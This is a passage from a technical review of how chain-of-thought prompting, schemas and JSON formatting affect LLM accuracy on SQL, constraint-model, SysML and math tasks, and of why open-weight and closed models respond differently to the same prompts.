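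They kept only the examples in which the final query returned the right result and the reasoning referred to the tables and columns in the correct query without mentioning the supplied answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on different versions of the data. The table gives the percentage of correct queries.

| Training data | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 81.0 |
| Questions and queries only | 60.0 | 83.1 |
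| With unchecked reasoning | 61.6 | 84.9 |
| With checked reasoning | 64.9 | 86.7 |

Training on unchecked reasoning raised the model's BIRD score by 1.6 points over training on questions and queries alone, and checking the reasoning added another 3.3. Some of that second gain may not come from better reasoning, because some questions in the original data have the wrong reference query and the filters would have removed some of these too. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered examples without their reasoning, which would have separated the two effects.

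The order of the reasoning steps also mattered. The shop example leaves FROM until last because that order worked best in these tests. With checked reasoning, it scored 64.9% on BIRD, compared with 62.6% for the usual SQL order. On Spider, the two orders scored within 0.1 points of each other.

The model produced these unreliable steps when it already had the answer. A model given only the question may produce them more or less often. For developers, plausible reasoning is a poor substitute for checking the query's result.

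### Constraint models

A constraint model describes a planning problem so that a program called a solver can find the best answer. Suppose the shop's van has room for 12 units of cargo. A large box takes 3 units and is worth 14.50, and a small one takes 2 and is worth 9.00. In MiniZinc, a common language for such models, with values in cents, this becomes:

```text
var 0..10: large;
var 0..10: small;
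constraint 3 * large + 2 * small <= 12;
solve maximize 1450 * large + 900 * small;
```

The solver loads four large boxes. Leaving out a semicolon between two lines would stop the model from running. With `>=` instead of `<=`, the model would still run, but the solver would load all 20 boxes.

*Text2Model* (Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda, 2026) measured both kinds of failure for GPT-5.2 on 1,318 problems. The chain-of-thought prompt instructed the model to work through the parameters, variables, constraints and objective, in that order. In some conditions, a second call then checked the result against either the problem description or MiniZinc's formal grammar.

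| Method | Ran | Right answer | Right among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,094 (83.0%) | 848 (64.3%) | 77.5% |
| Chain of thought | 1,163 (88.2%) | 913 (69.3%) | 78.5% |
| Chain of thought, then check against description | 1,246 (94.5%) | 927 (70.3%) | 74.4% |
| Chain of thought, then check against grammar | 1,271 (96.4%) | 956 (72.5%) | 75.2% |

The chain-of-thought prompt raised both validity and the share of right answers by about 5 points. The generated models that ran were hardly more likely to be right than those produced without it, so most of the benefit seems to come from getting more models to run. The grammar check got another 108 models to run but added only 43 right answers.

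The gain may come entirely from advice on writing MiniZinc rather than from the reasoning steps. The chain-of-thought prompt included such advice, for example to give every variable bounds and declare things in the right order, but the direct prompt did not. Kadıoğlu and colleagues did not test the advice without the steps.

The gain was also uneven. The researchers seem to have checked only five of the nine problem collections by hand, and these hold 110 problems in total. On these problems, the chain-of-thought prompt increased the number of working models from 71 to 77, but the number of right answers rose only from 41 to 42. Nearly all the rest of the gain in right answers came from collections of textbook-style optimisation problems. The study is the best evidence that a reasoning prompt can help with a less common language, but the benefit may be small on problems that look less like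 textbook exercises.

### System models

Engineers use SysML to describe the parts of a system, such as a vehicle or traffic light, and how they connect and behave. *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SysMBench, a set of 151 short requirements with reference models in SysML's text form.

GPT-4.1 scored the outputs by breaking each model into small claims, such as "a vehicle has an engine". Precision is the share of the generated model's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the generated model covers. The researchers also measured text similarity with BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words.

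With a direct prompt, Claude 3 Opus had a BLEU score of 2.6%, a precision of 70% and a recall of 56%. The other prompts changed these scores as follows:

- Chain of thought lowered recall to 43%.
- One worked example raised BLEU to 6.1% but lowered recall to 47%.
- A partial grammar of SysML raised BLEU to 10.2% but lowered precision to 57%.

The example and the grammar therefore made the output look more like the reference but made its content worse. The researchers suggest that the model added optional elements to fit the grammar.

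They blame the chain-of-thought result on reasoning that introduced redundant or half-finished elements. But their prompt told the model to think "in a hidden scratchpad" and then output only SysML. Claude 3 Opus has no thinking mode and can reason only in the text it returns, so if it followed the instruction, it wrote no reasoning steps. The test may therefore have compared two wordings of a direct prompt, and it is weak evidence that reasoning harms system models.

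The one faulty output that the researchers print for this prompt supports that reading, since it contains only code. Like the reference, it describes a vehicle with an engine, a transmission and four wheels. It mainly omits a general list of parts to which the reference assigns each component, so part of the low recall may reflect modelling style.

SysMBench also does not measure whether the generated models are valid. The researchers used a SysML interpreter to check that the reference models compiled, but not to score the generated ones.

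### Process diagrams and clinical records

A reasoning prompt can add little once a model has been fine-tuned on direct answers. In *INSTRUBPM*, Çelikmasat, Özgövde and Aydemir (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on about 21,500 descriptions of business processes, each paired with a diagram in a text format called DOT. Asking the trained model to reason first lowered its BLEU score from 83.1% to 81.9%. Two other measures of text similarity fell by 0.6 and 1.6 points. These differences are small, and the result may not hold for models without such training.

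Something similar happened when models assigned standard medical codes to German tumour diagnoses. According to *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), Qwen3 models no longer used their thinking mode after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, turning thinking on did not improve accuracy and often lowered it, although partly correct answers became slightly more common.

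Validity hardly changed either. Qwen3-32B gave malformed answers 22% of the time without thinking and 18% with it, while fine-tuning cut the rate to 0.42%. The 4-point difference is weak evidence of an improvement because the researchers tested thinking on only a tenth of the data, as it made each answer more than 100 times slower.

A much broader 2025 study, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared direct and chain-of-thought prompts for 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, and concluded that chain of thought may make results less reliable. The tasks cover eight types of work with clinical text, so the overall result doesn't show how chain of thought affects filling in a structured record. The two studies give no reason to expect reasoning to help with extracting data from clinical text, but a developer would still need to test it on the actual records.

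### Can reasoning make up for missing knowledge?

One explanation for the weak results is that reasoning can only use information the model already has. In the shop's database, a model can infer from the column names that `orders` links `customers` to `order_lines`, but it can't confirm that `products.price` holds today's price, because that depends on how the shop uses the column.

Reasoning can help a model recall facts from its training, but it may also lead the model to invent them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that thinking made both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more accurate on the factual questions of SimpleQA. GPT-5 also hallucinated less often, but Gemini's hallucination rate rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. Similarly, reasoning about a rare language might help a model recall a half-remembered rule or lead it to invent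 one. With a private schema, however, the model has no learned facts to recall.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, reasoning before each query did not make up for missing parts of the schema. Their software first cut the database description down to the tables and columns that seemed relevant. When they switched off one of its search steps, the share of necessary tables and columns that reached the model fell from 98.1% to 92.3%. Accuracy on BIRD fell from 64.9% to 61.1%, even though the description was shorter and contained far less irrelevant material.

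Too much information also hurt the same model, which scored only 59.7% with the full schema in the prompt. Providing the right part of the schema therefore made a larger difference than adding reasoning to the training data.

Examples can show a model the conventions of an unfamiliar format. In *LLM4SFC*, Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) generated sequential function charts, which control industrial machines step by step. Most such charts are company secrets, so few appear in training data. Adding three similar charts to the prompt raised the success rate of fine-tuned open-weight models from about 40% to about 70%. Enforcing the format raised it even more, from about 15% to about 70%.

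The researchers counted any valid chart as a success, though a valid chart may still do the wrong thing. They don't say that they kept charts from the same project apart, so some examples may have been closely related to the chart the model had to write. They also did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so the study shows that examples help but not that reasoning would have failed.

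Results were similar for business-process diagrams. Untuned models scored about half as much when the prompt lacked the format's conventions and a sample diagram. Even with both, Qwen3-4B scored only 44.5% on matching the structure of the reference diagram. Fine-tuning raised its score to 99.4%. Closed models scored between 30% and 44% with the same help and a medium level of thinking.

That gap overstates how much general knowledge the models lacked. The training and test descriptions came from the same dataset, so Çelikmasat and colleagues' model also learned patterns specific to it. One of its 180 diagrams didn't parse, and judging by the scores, the other 179 matched the reference structure exactly. Results that good suggest the test descriptions closely resembled those in training.

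SysMBench is the main evidence against the explanation, because a worked example and a grammar both made the content worse. One example may be too few for a language with dozens of constructs, and it may lead the model to copy features that the new system doesn't need. A grammar defines which constructs are legal but not when to use them.

The MiniZinc results are similarly mixed. Compared with chain of thought alone, the grammar check made 108 more MiniZinc models run, but the check against the problem description made 83 more run without a grammar. Most of the improvement in validity may therefore have come from having GPT-5.2 review its work. The grammar check had a clearer advantage in correct answers, adding 43 compared with the description check's 14.

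Error messages from a compiler or database can help only when something fails to run. Zhang and colleagues passed any such messages to a second model, which they had trained to correct queries. This raised accuracy on BIRD by 0.8 to 1.6 points, depending on the base model. With an untrained DeepSeek-Coder as the corrector, accuracy fell by 4.6 points because the model tended to rewrite queries from scratch. The trained corrector also looked for mistakes in meaning, so the messages may account for only part of the gain.

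The missing-knowledge explanation fits private schemas best. It is less certain for rare languages, because none of these studies varied reasoning and documentation independently for the same model and task. It is therefore hard to tell whether failures on SysML tasks come from missing knowledge of the language or from misread requirements. The results also vary too much between languages to predict the effect on hardware descriptions or infrastructure configuration.

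In the shop example, mistakenly using today's prices would not trigger an error message, and more reasoning might only produce a more confident guess. The model would have the information it needs if the schema included a one-line note that `order_lines.unit_price` is the price charged and `products.price` is the current price.

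## Why do open-weight and closed models respond differently to the same prompt?

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average when a prompt requested a format, while three of the four closed models did not. Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its calculations, so the difference must come from something that tends to accompany open or closed release, such as the model's size, its training on schemas, a thinking mode, the template around the prompt, a token limit or the software that runs the model.

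### Ability and sensitivity to prompts

Many comparisons of open-weight and closed models measure ability rather than sensitivity to a prompt. If one model scores 60% in both free text and JSON and another scores 90% in both, the format affects neither. One such comparison, *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), reports average scores of 0.539 for closed models and 0.314 for open-weight ones on code that has to match a particular library version. The two groups' scores overlap, and the averages don't show how either group would respond to a different prompt.

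Open-weight and closed models also differ little in ability on some structured tasks. Singh and colleagues measured a Value Accuracy of 0.801 for the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B, 0.798 for GPT-5.4 and 0.779 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) covers much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-2.4T, on security tasks that involve writing queries and detection rules. The best open-weight and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on every measure. On two measures, changing the scoring method moved the higher median from the open-weight group to the closed group.

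*NIBench* (2026) addresses the question more directly because it varies the prompt. Nineteen models did 56 brain-imaging tasks, with and without a detailed analysis protocol. Removing the protocol lowered the closed models' scores by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the open-weight models' by 0.38. However, every closed model already outscored every open-weight one when both had the protocol. Weaker models may depend more on detailed instructions, whether or not their weights are open.

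### Four closed models and a heavy schema

Fan found very large differences among closed models. Fan tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The chain-of-thought prompt was a single line. The heavy JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required the model to restate and classify the problem, list the known and unknown values, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, check each step, and verify the result by another method before answering.

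A long list of demands might lower accuracy in any format, so Fan also wrote a prompt that asked for much the same content in prose. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Chain of thought | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not given | 44.0 |
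| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's score fell 8 points with detailed prose and another 28 when the same content was put in JSON. A similar XML schema lowered the score about as much as the JSON one. On the easier problems of GSM8K, no model's score changed by more than 4 points when it had to use JSON.

The prose prompt controls well for the length and detail of the instructions, but not for the length of the answer. JSON adds field names, quotation marks and brackets, and Fan limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. A model could therefore finish its answer in prose but reach the limit before finishing the same answer in JSON.

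### Lighter schemas, delayed formatting and function calls

Fan compared four versions of the schema to find out how much its complexity mattered. The minimal schema had only an answer field, and the light one added a reasoning field before it. The medium schema had fields for an approach, a list of steps and an answer. The heavy schema was the one above. These tests ran separately, so the chain-of-thought scores differ slightly from those in the first table.

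| Model | Chain of thought | Minimal | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With the light schema, no model scored more than a point below chain of thought. JSON syntax alone was therefore not the problem.

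With the minimal schema, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17%, as one would expect from a model that has to answer hard problems immediately. Haiku scored 89.7%, which is hard to believe without written steps. It may have ignored the instruction to return only JSON and written its reasoning around the record. The scoring program would have accepted this, because it used the last number in the response when it couldn't read the JSON. GPT-4o may have lost more accuracy partly because it followed the instruction.

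A model is less able to ignore the format when it is forced to call a function. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% with chain of thought, 51% in the provider's JSON mode, 34% with the heavy schema and 10% when it had to reply with a function call. In the forced calls, it wrote only the function's arguments, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, it called the function in 8 of 100 responses and scored 57%. Haiku could write text before its function call and scored 88%.

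Fan also tried delayed formatting, where the model solves the problem in ordinary language and then writes the JSON in the same response. This raised Haiku from 54.3% to 82.0%, GPT-4o-mini from 37.4% to 56.7% and GPT-4o from 42.0% to 58.3%. Fan takes the recovery as evidence that reasoning and formatting compete when a model does both at once. But the delayed version also used a much smaller schema, with three top-level fields. All three models did at least as well when they reasoned inside the record with the light schema as they did with delayed formatting, so the smaller schema could account for most of the recovery.

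### Why Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in one study and none in another

When Lee and colleagues requested JSON from Haiku 4.5, its score on MATH rose by 1.1 points. With JSON enforced, it rose by 3.0. Fan measured a loss of 36.2 points on problems from the same benchmark. Most of the contradiction comes from the token limit, which was 8,192 for Lee and colleagues and 2,048 for Fan, who later reran the heavy schema with higher limits:

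| Prompt | Token limit | Correct (%) | Reached the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2,048 | 88.7 | 0 |
| Heavy JSON | 2,048 | 52.5 | 49 |
| Heavy JSON | 4,096 | 81.7 | 9 |
| Heavy JSON | 8,192 | 84.0 | 2 |

Raising the token limit to 8,192 restored 31.5 of the 36.2 points lost. At the lower limit, 49 of Haiku's responses ran out of tokens, and 45 of those were wrong. Haiku got about 47 problems wrong in total, so nearly all its errors were unfinished answers. Fan examined 35 of Haiku's failures and classified 20 as omitted reasoning. Many of those responses may have lacked reasoning because they reached the limit, not because the model cut its working short to fill in the fields.

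The schemas differed too. Lee and colleagues used two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, as in the light schema. In Fan's tests, Haiku scored 4.3 points higher with the light schema than with chain of thought, so the studies' results agree when the schemas are similar. The remaining loss of 4.7 points with the heavy schema may come from its extra fields or from using only the hardest problems, but it is small enough to be chance.

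The 2,048-token limit doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss, because none of its responses reached it, and raising it to 8,192 only moved the model's score from 34% to 36%. GPT-4o-mini wrote 852 tokens with the heavy schema, compared with 752 with chain of thought. It presumably used some of those tokens to restate the problem and describe pitfalls instead of solving it.

### Does spare capacity explain the pattern?

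Fan argues that formatting takes up some of a model's limited capacity, so it does little harm until a task brings the model close to its limit. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, JSON did tend to do more harm when the model was less accurate on the other hard benchmarks (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.047). This is modest evidence because the combinations include only four models.

The individual models fit the theory less well. Haiku and Sonnet had almost equal scores with chain of thought, but only Haiku lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini started with a higher score than GPT-4o and lost more than twice as much.

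Fan responds that two equally accurate models can differ in spare capacity, and treats answer length as a sign of it. On 77 problems that both Claude models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. But Haiku's longer answers support a simpler explanation. A model that writes seven times as much reaches a token limit sooner, whether or not reasoning and formatting compete. Sonnet's 94 tokens are also surprisingly few for a hard competition problem. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, its median was 4 tokens, although it was prompted to give steps. Either Sonnet could answer almost directly or the count missed some of its reasoning.

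The result for Sonnet is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores with the chain-of-thought prompt and the light and medium schemas stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. If the later scores are more accurate, Sonnet loses about as much as Haiku and the contrast behind the theory disappears. Sonnet's score may have dropped because it had started writing longer answers, which would reach the limit first with the heavy schema. Fan doesn't report how many of the later answers reached the limit.

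A test of Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to show that even the strongest closed models can lose accuracy when they answer in JSON. On 133 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, its score fell from 96.2% with chain of thought to 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only with chain of thought and three only with JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the score fell by 4.0 points (p = 0.169).

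Combining the two sets gives p = 0.024, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. Adding 500 problems from a third, much harder benchmark raises p to 0.17. With thinking on, Opus scored 94.7% on AIME in JSON and 96.2% in free text. A small loss from JSON is plausible, but it would be hard to explain under the theory, because a model that scores this high in free text should have spare capacity.

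### Size and training on schemas

The open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The closed models' sizes are secret, so their advantage could be due to size. Written steps also tended to hurt smaller models more in some of the coding tests.

But size can't explain every difference. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a JSON grammar on 200 GSM8K problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, though both are open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters. Asking for JSON without enforcing it had little effect or helped, whereas Lee and colleagues found that the request caused most of the loss. School math problems may be too easy for the request to hurt performance.

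Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, tested much larger open-weight models. Each model had to decide which of seven or eight tools a customer-service or mental-health message required. It either made ordinary JSON function calls or wrote "yes" or "no" beside each tool's name. A response counted as correct only if it chose exactly the right tools.

| Model | Weights | JSON calls (%) | Plain text (%) |
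|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Open | 40 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 38 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 72 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 78 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 65 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 72 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 83 | 95 |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 72 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 85 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 86 | 92 |

Plain text improved the open-weight models' scores by an average of 26.1 points and the closed models' scores by 10.6. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout account for most of this difference. Without them, the open-weight models' average gain is about 16 points. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and gained the most from plain text, so scale alone doesn't make a model good at JSON calls.

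Johnson and colleagues suggest that closed models gained less because their developers spend more on training them to call functions. They didn't test this, and the two prompts they compared differed in more than format. In the plain-text prompt, they asked the model to think first and made it consider every tool, but they did neither in the JSON prompt. They also ran all the open-weight models through one hosting company, whose function-calling software could have lowered some of the JSON scores.

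Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training matters. Their reinforcement learning made Llama-3.1-8B better than GPT-4o at satisfying complex schemas without increasing its size, although this doesn't show that such training protects mathematical reasoning. GPT-5.4-nano had trouble with enforced XML but not enforced JSON, which also suggests that training matters.

Closed models from the same company can format output very differently. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema in the prompt, without enforcing it, and let them retry after errors. Each run required three valid records, which took Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 3.04 attempts and Haiku 4.5 an average of 7.96. The most common fault across the nine models was wrapping the JSON in Markdown code fences, which a strict parser rejects. Removing the fences made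 only 48% of those outputs valid, because the rest also broke a schema rule, usually a length limit.

### Thinking modes and prompt templates

A thinking mode can greatly reduce the quality lost when a format is required, but both open-weight and closed models have such modes. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sorts 42 models into three types by whether they reason by default and whether users can turn the reasoning off. Each type includes both open-weight and closed models. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 is in the same type as the closed GPT-5.5, Gemma 4 31B is with Claude Opus 4.7, and Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct is with Gemini 2.0 Flash. An experiment that leaves every model on its default setting may therefore compare a model that reasons with one that doesn't.

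A schema can also affect reasoning models differently. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), two open-weight models wrote their reasoning as part of the response, so the schema constrained the reasoning too. The researchers had to add a test that constrained only the answer. A model whose service keeps reasoning in a separate channel wouldn't have this problem.

Prompt templates can also affect how a model responds. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and prompts should use the same markers. A closed model's service adds them automatically, but anyone running an open-weight model has to make sure the software uses the right ones. A mistake can make the model look worse at following instructions than it is. Pan and colleagues attribute changes such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gain in JSON validity to the combination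 of model and prompt template, not to the model's ability alone.

### Do chain-of-thought prompts lose value in newer models?

If newer closed models reason without being asked, an old prompt might help only the open-weight models. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 195 Python tasks from real projects, running every prompt three times. The averages below, calculated from their counts, show how many tasks each model solved.

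| Model | Plain request | Step-by-step instruction | Examples | Right and wrong worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 72.0 | 69.7 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 76.3 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 |

The step-by-step instruction slightly lowered the scores of both GPT models and both Qwen models in the study by Rudyk and colleagues. Their results for this instruction therefore don't support their conclusion that newer GPT models need less help from prompts while Qwen models continue to benefit. The instruction didn't help the older versions either, and the apparent improvement for Qwen is only a smaller drop in score.

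Mistral is the only model family in which a benefit disappeared. With the instruction, Mistral-7B solved about seven more tasks and Mistral-Large solved three fewer. But Mistral-Large is also much bigger, with 123 billion parameters, so size may matter more than age. The researchers also added template markers by hand for Mistral-7B but not for Mistral-Large. They ran both models through a hosted service that may have added the markers automatically, in which case Mistral-7B received them twice.

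The study may also understate the harm from longer responses. Rudyk and colleagues dropped 23 tasks because at least one attempt produced no usable code, sometimes because it had reached the 1,024-token limit.

Examples gave the models information about the task and usually helped more than the bare instruction. The results only partly fit the idea of aging, because GPT-4o gained less than GPT-3.5 Turbo from ordinary examples but slightly more from a mixture of right and wrong worked examples.

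*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) gives a reason the chain-of-thought instruction might lose its effect in general. Newer models train on so much step-by-step material that they often write out steps for a math question even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. The instruction then no longer adds the steps, though they may be as useful as ever. This applies equally to open-weight and closed models, and one of the paper's examples is the open-weight math model Mathstral.

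### Software that changes what a model can do

The software that serves a model can also create a difference that looks like a weakness in the model. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that several open-weight models called tools normally without a JSON schema but stopped when one was enforced. They traced the cause to the grammar mask, which blocks the tag that starts a tool call if the response has to begin with a brace. A model handling a shop order, for example, could no longer call the function that adds up the order and would have to write a total on its own. Separating the tool call from the final record restored the calls without changing the weights.

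Two companies that host the same open-weight model can also provide different services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined hosted models in late 2025 and found that providers differed in how much text they accepted, which features they supported and how they reported errors. Some may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization). The study didn't measure how these differences affected accuracy. Even at 4 bits per weight, open-weight models were competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biomedical questions with enforced schemas in *Are Smaller Open-Weight LLMs Closing the Gap to Proprietary Models* (Stachura, Konieczna and Nowak, 2025).

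The company that runs a closed model can change the service without telling anyone. Most of the model names that Verma used identify an endpoint but not a fixed version of the model. When Rudyk and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study with GPT-4o, it solved 42.3% of the 195 tasks with a plain request, compared with 47.7% in the original. Their token limit or a change in the service may have contributed to this 5.4-point difference, which is several times larger than the 0.9 points that GPT-4o lost from the step-by-step instruction.

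Even an unchanged service can give different answers to the same prompt. *ClosureBench* (2026) notes that hosted models aren't fully deterministic at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. The variation over three runs was small, though, and would not explain a fall from 93% to 60%.

Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model's weights and serving software can repeat an experiment on the same model years later. They have no such guarantee if they use the model through someone else's service.

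### An experiment that could isolate the cause

A better experiment would use open-weight models throughout, because researchers can then change one feature at a time. To test schema training, they could train two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on ordinary answers and the other on the same answers in JSON. To test size, they could repeat this with several models from one family. Each copy would answer the same problems in three formats (free text, a light schema and a heavy schema), with thinking on and off where the model allows it. The token limit would have to be high enough that almost no response reached it.

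The quantity to compare is the change in the format tax:

$$\Delta = (F_1 - S_1) - (F_0 - S_0)$$

F is accuracy in free text and S is accuracy with the schema. Subscript 1 marks the copy with schema training and 0 the copy without it. If the schema lowers the untrained copy's accuracy from 70% to 64% and the trained copy's from 72% to 71%, Δ is 1 − 6 = −5 points, so training has removed most of the loss. Comparing only the schema scores, 71% and 64%, would also count the trained copy's 2-point lead in free text.

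Such a test needs far more than 100 problems. Lee and colleagues found that requesting a format from open-weight models changed about a quarter of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, 100 problems leave a standard error of about 5 points in each copy's loss, so a Δ of −5 could not be distinguished from sampling error. With 2,000 problems, the standard error is about 1.1 points for each loss and about 1.6 for Δ.

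To test the effect of the service, researchers could run the same weights on their own machine and through several hosting companies, with the same template and precision wherever the hosts allow it. Any consistent difference would then come from the service. Only a closed model's developers could run the training part of the experiment on it, because nobody else can make a copy without the schema training. Outsiders can still match the problems, schemas and token limits, which would remove the largest known distortion in the results for Haiku.
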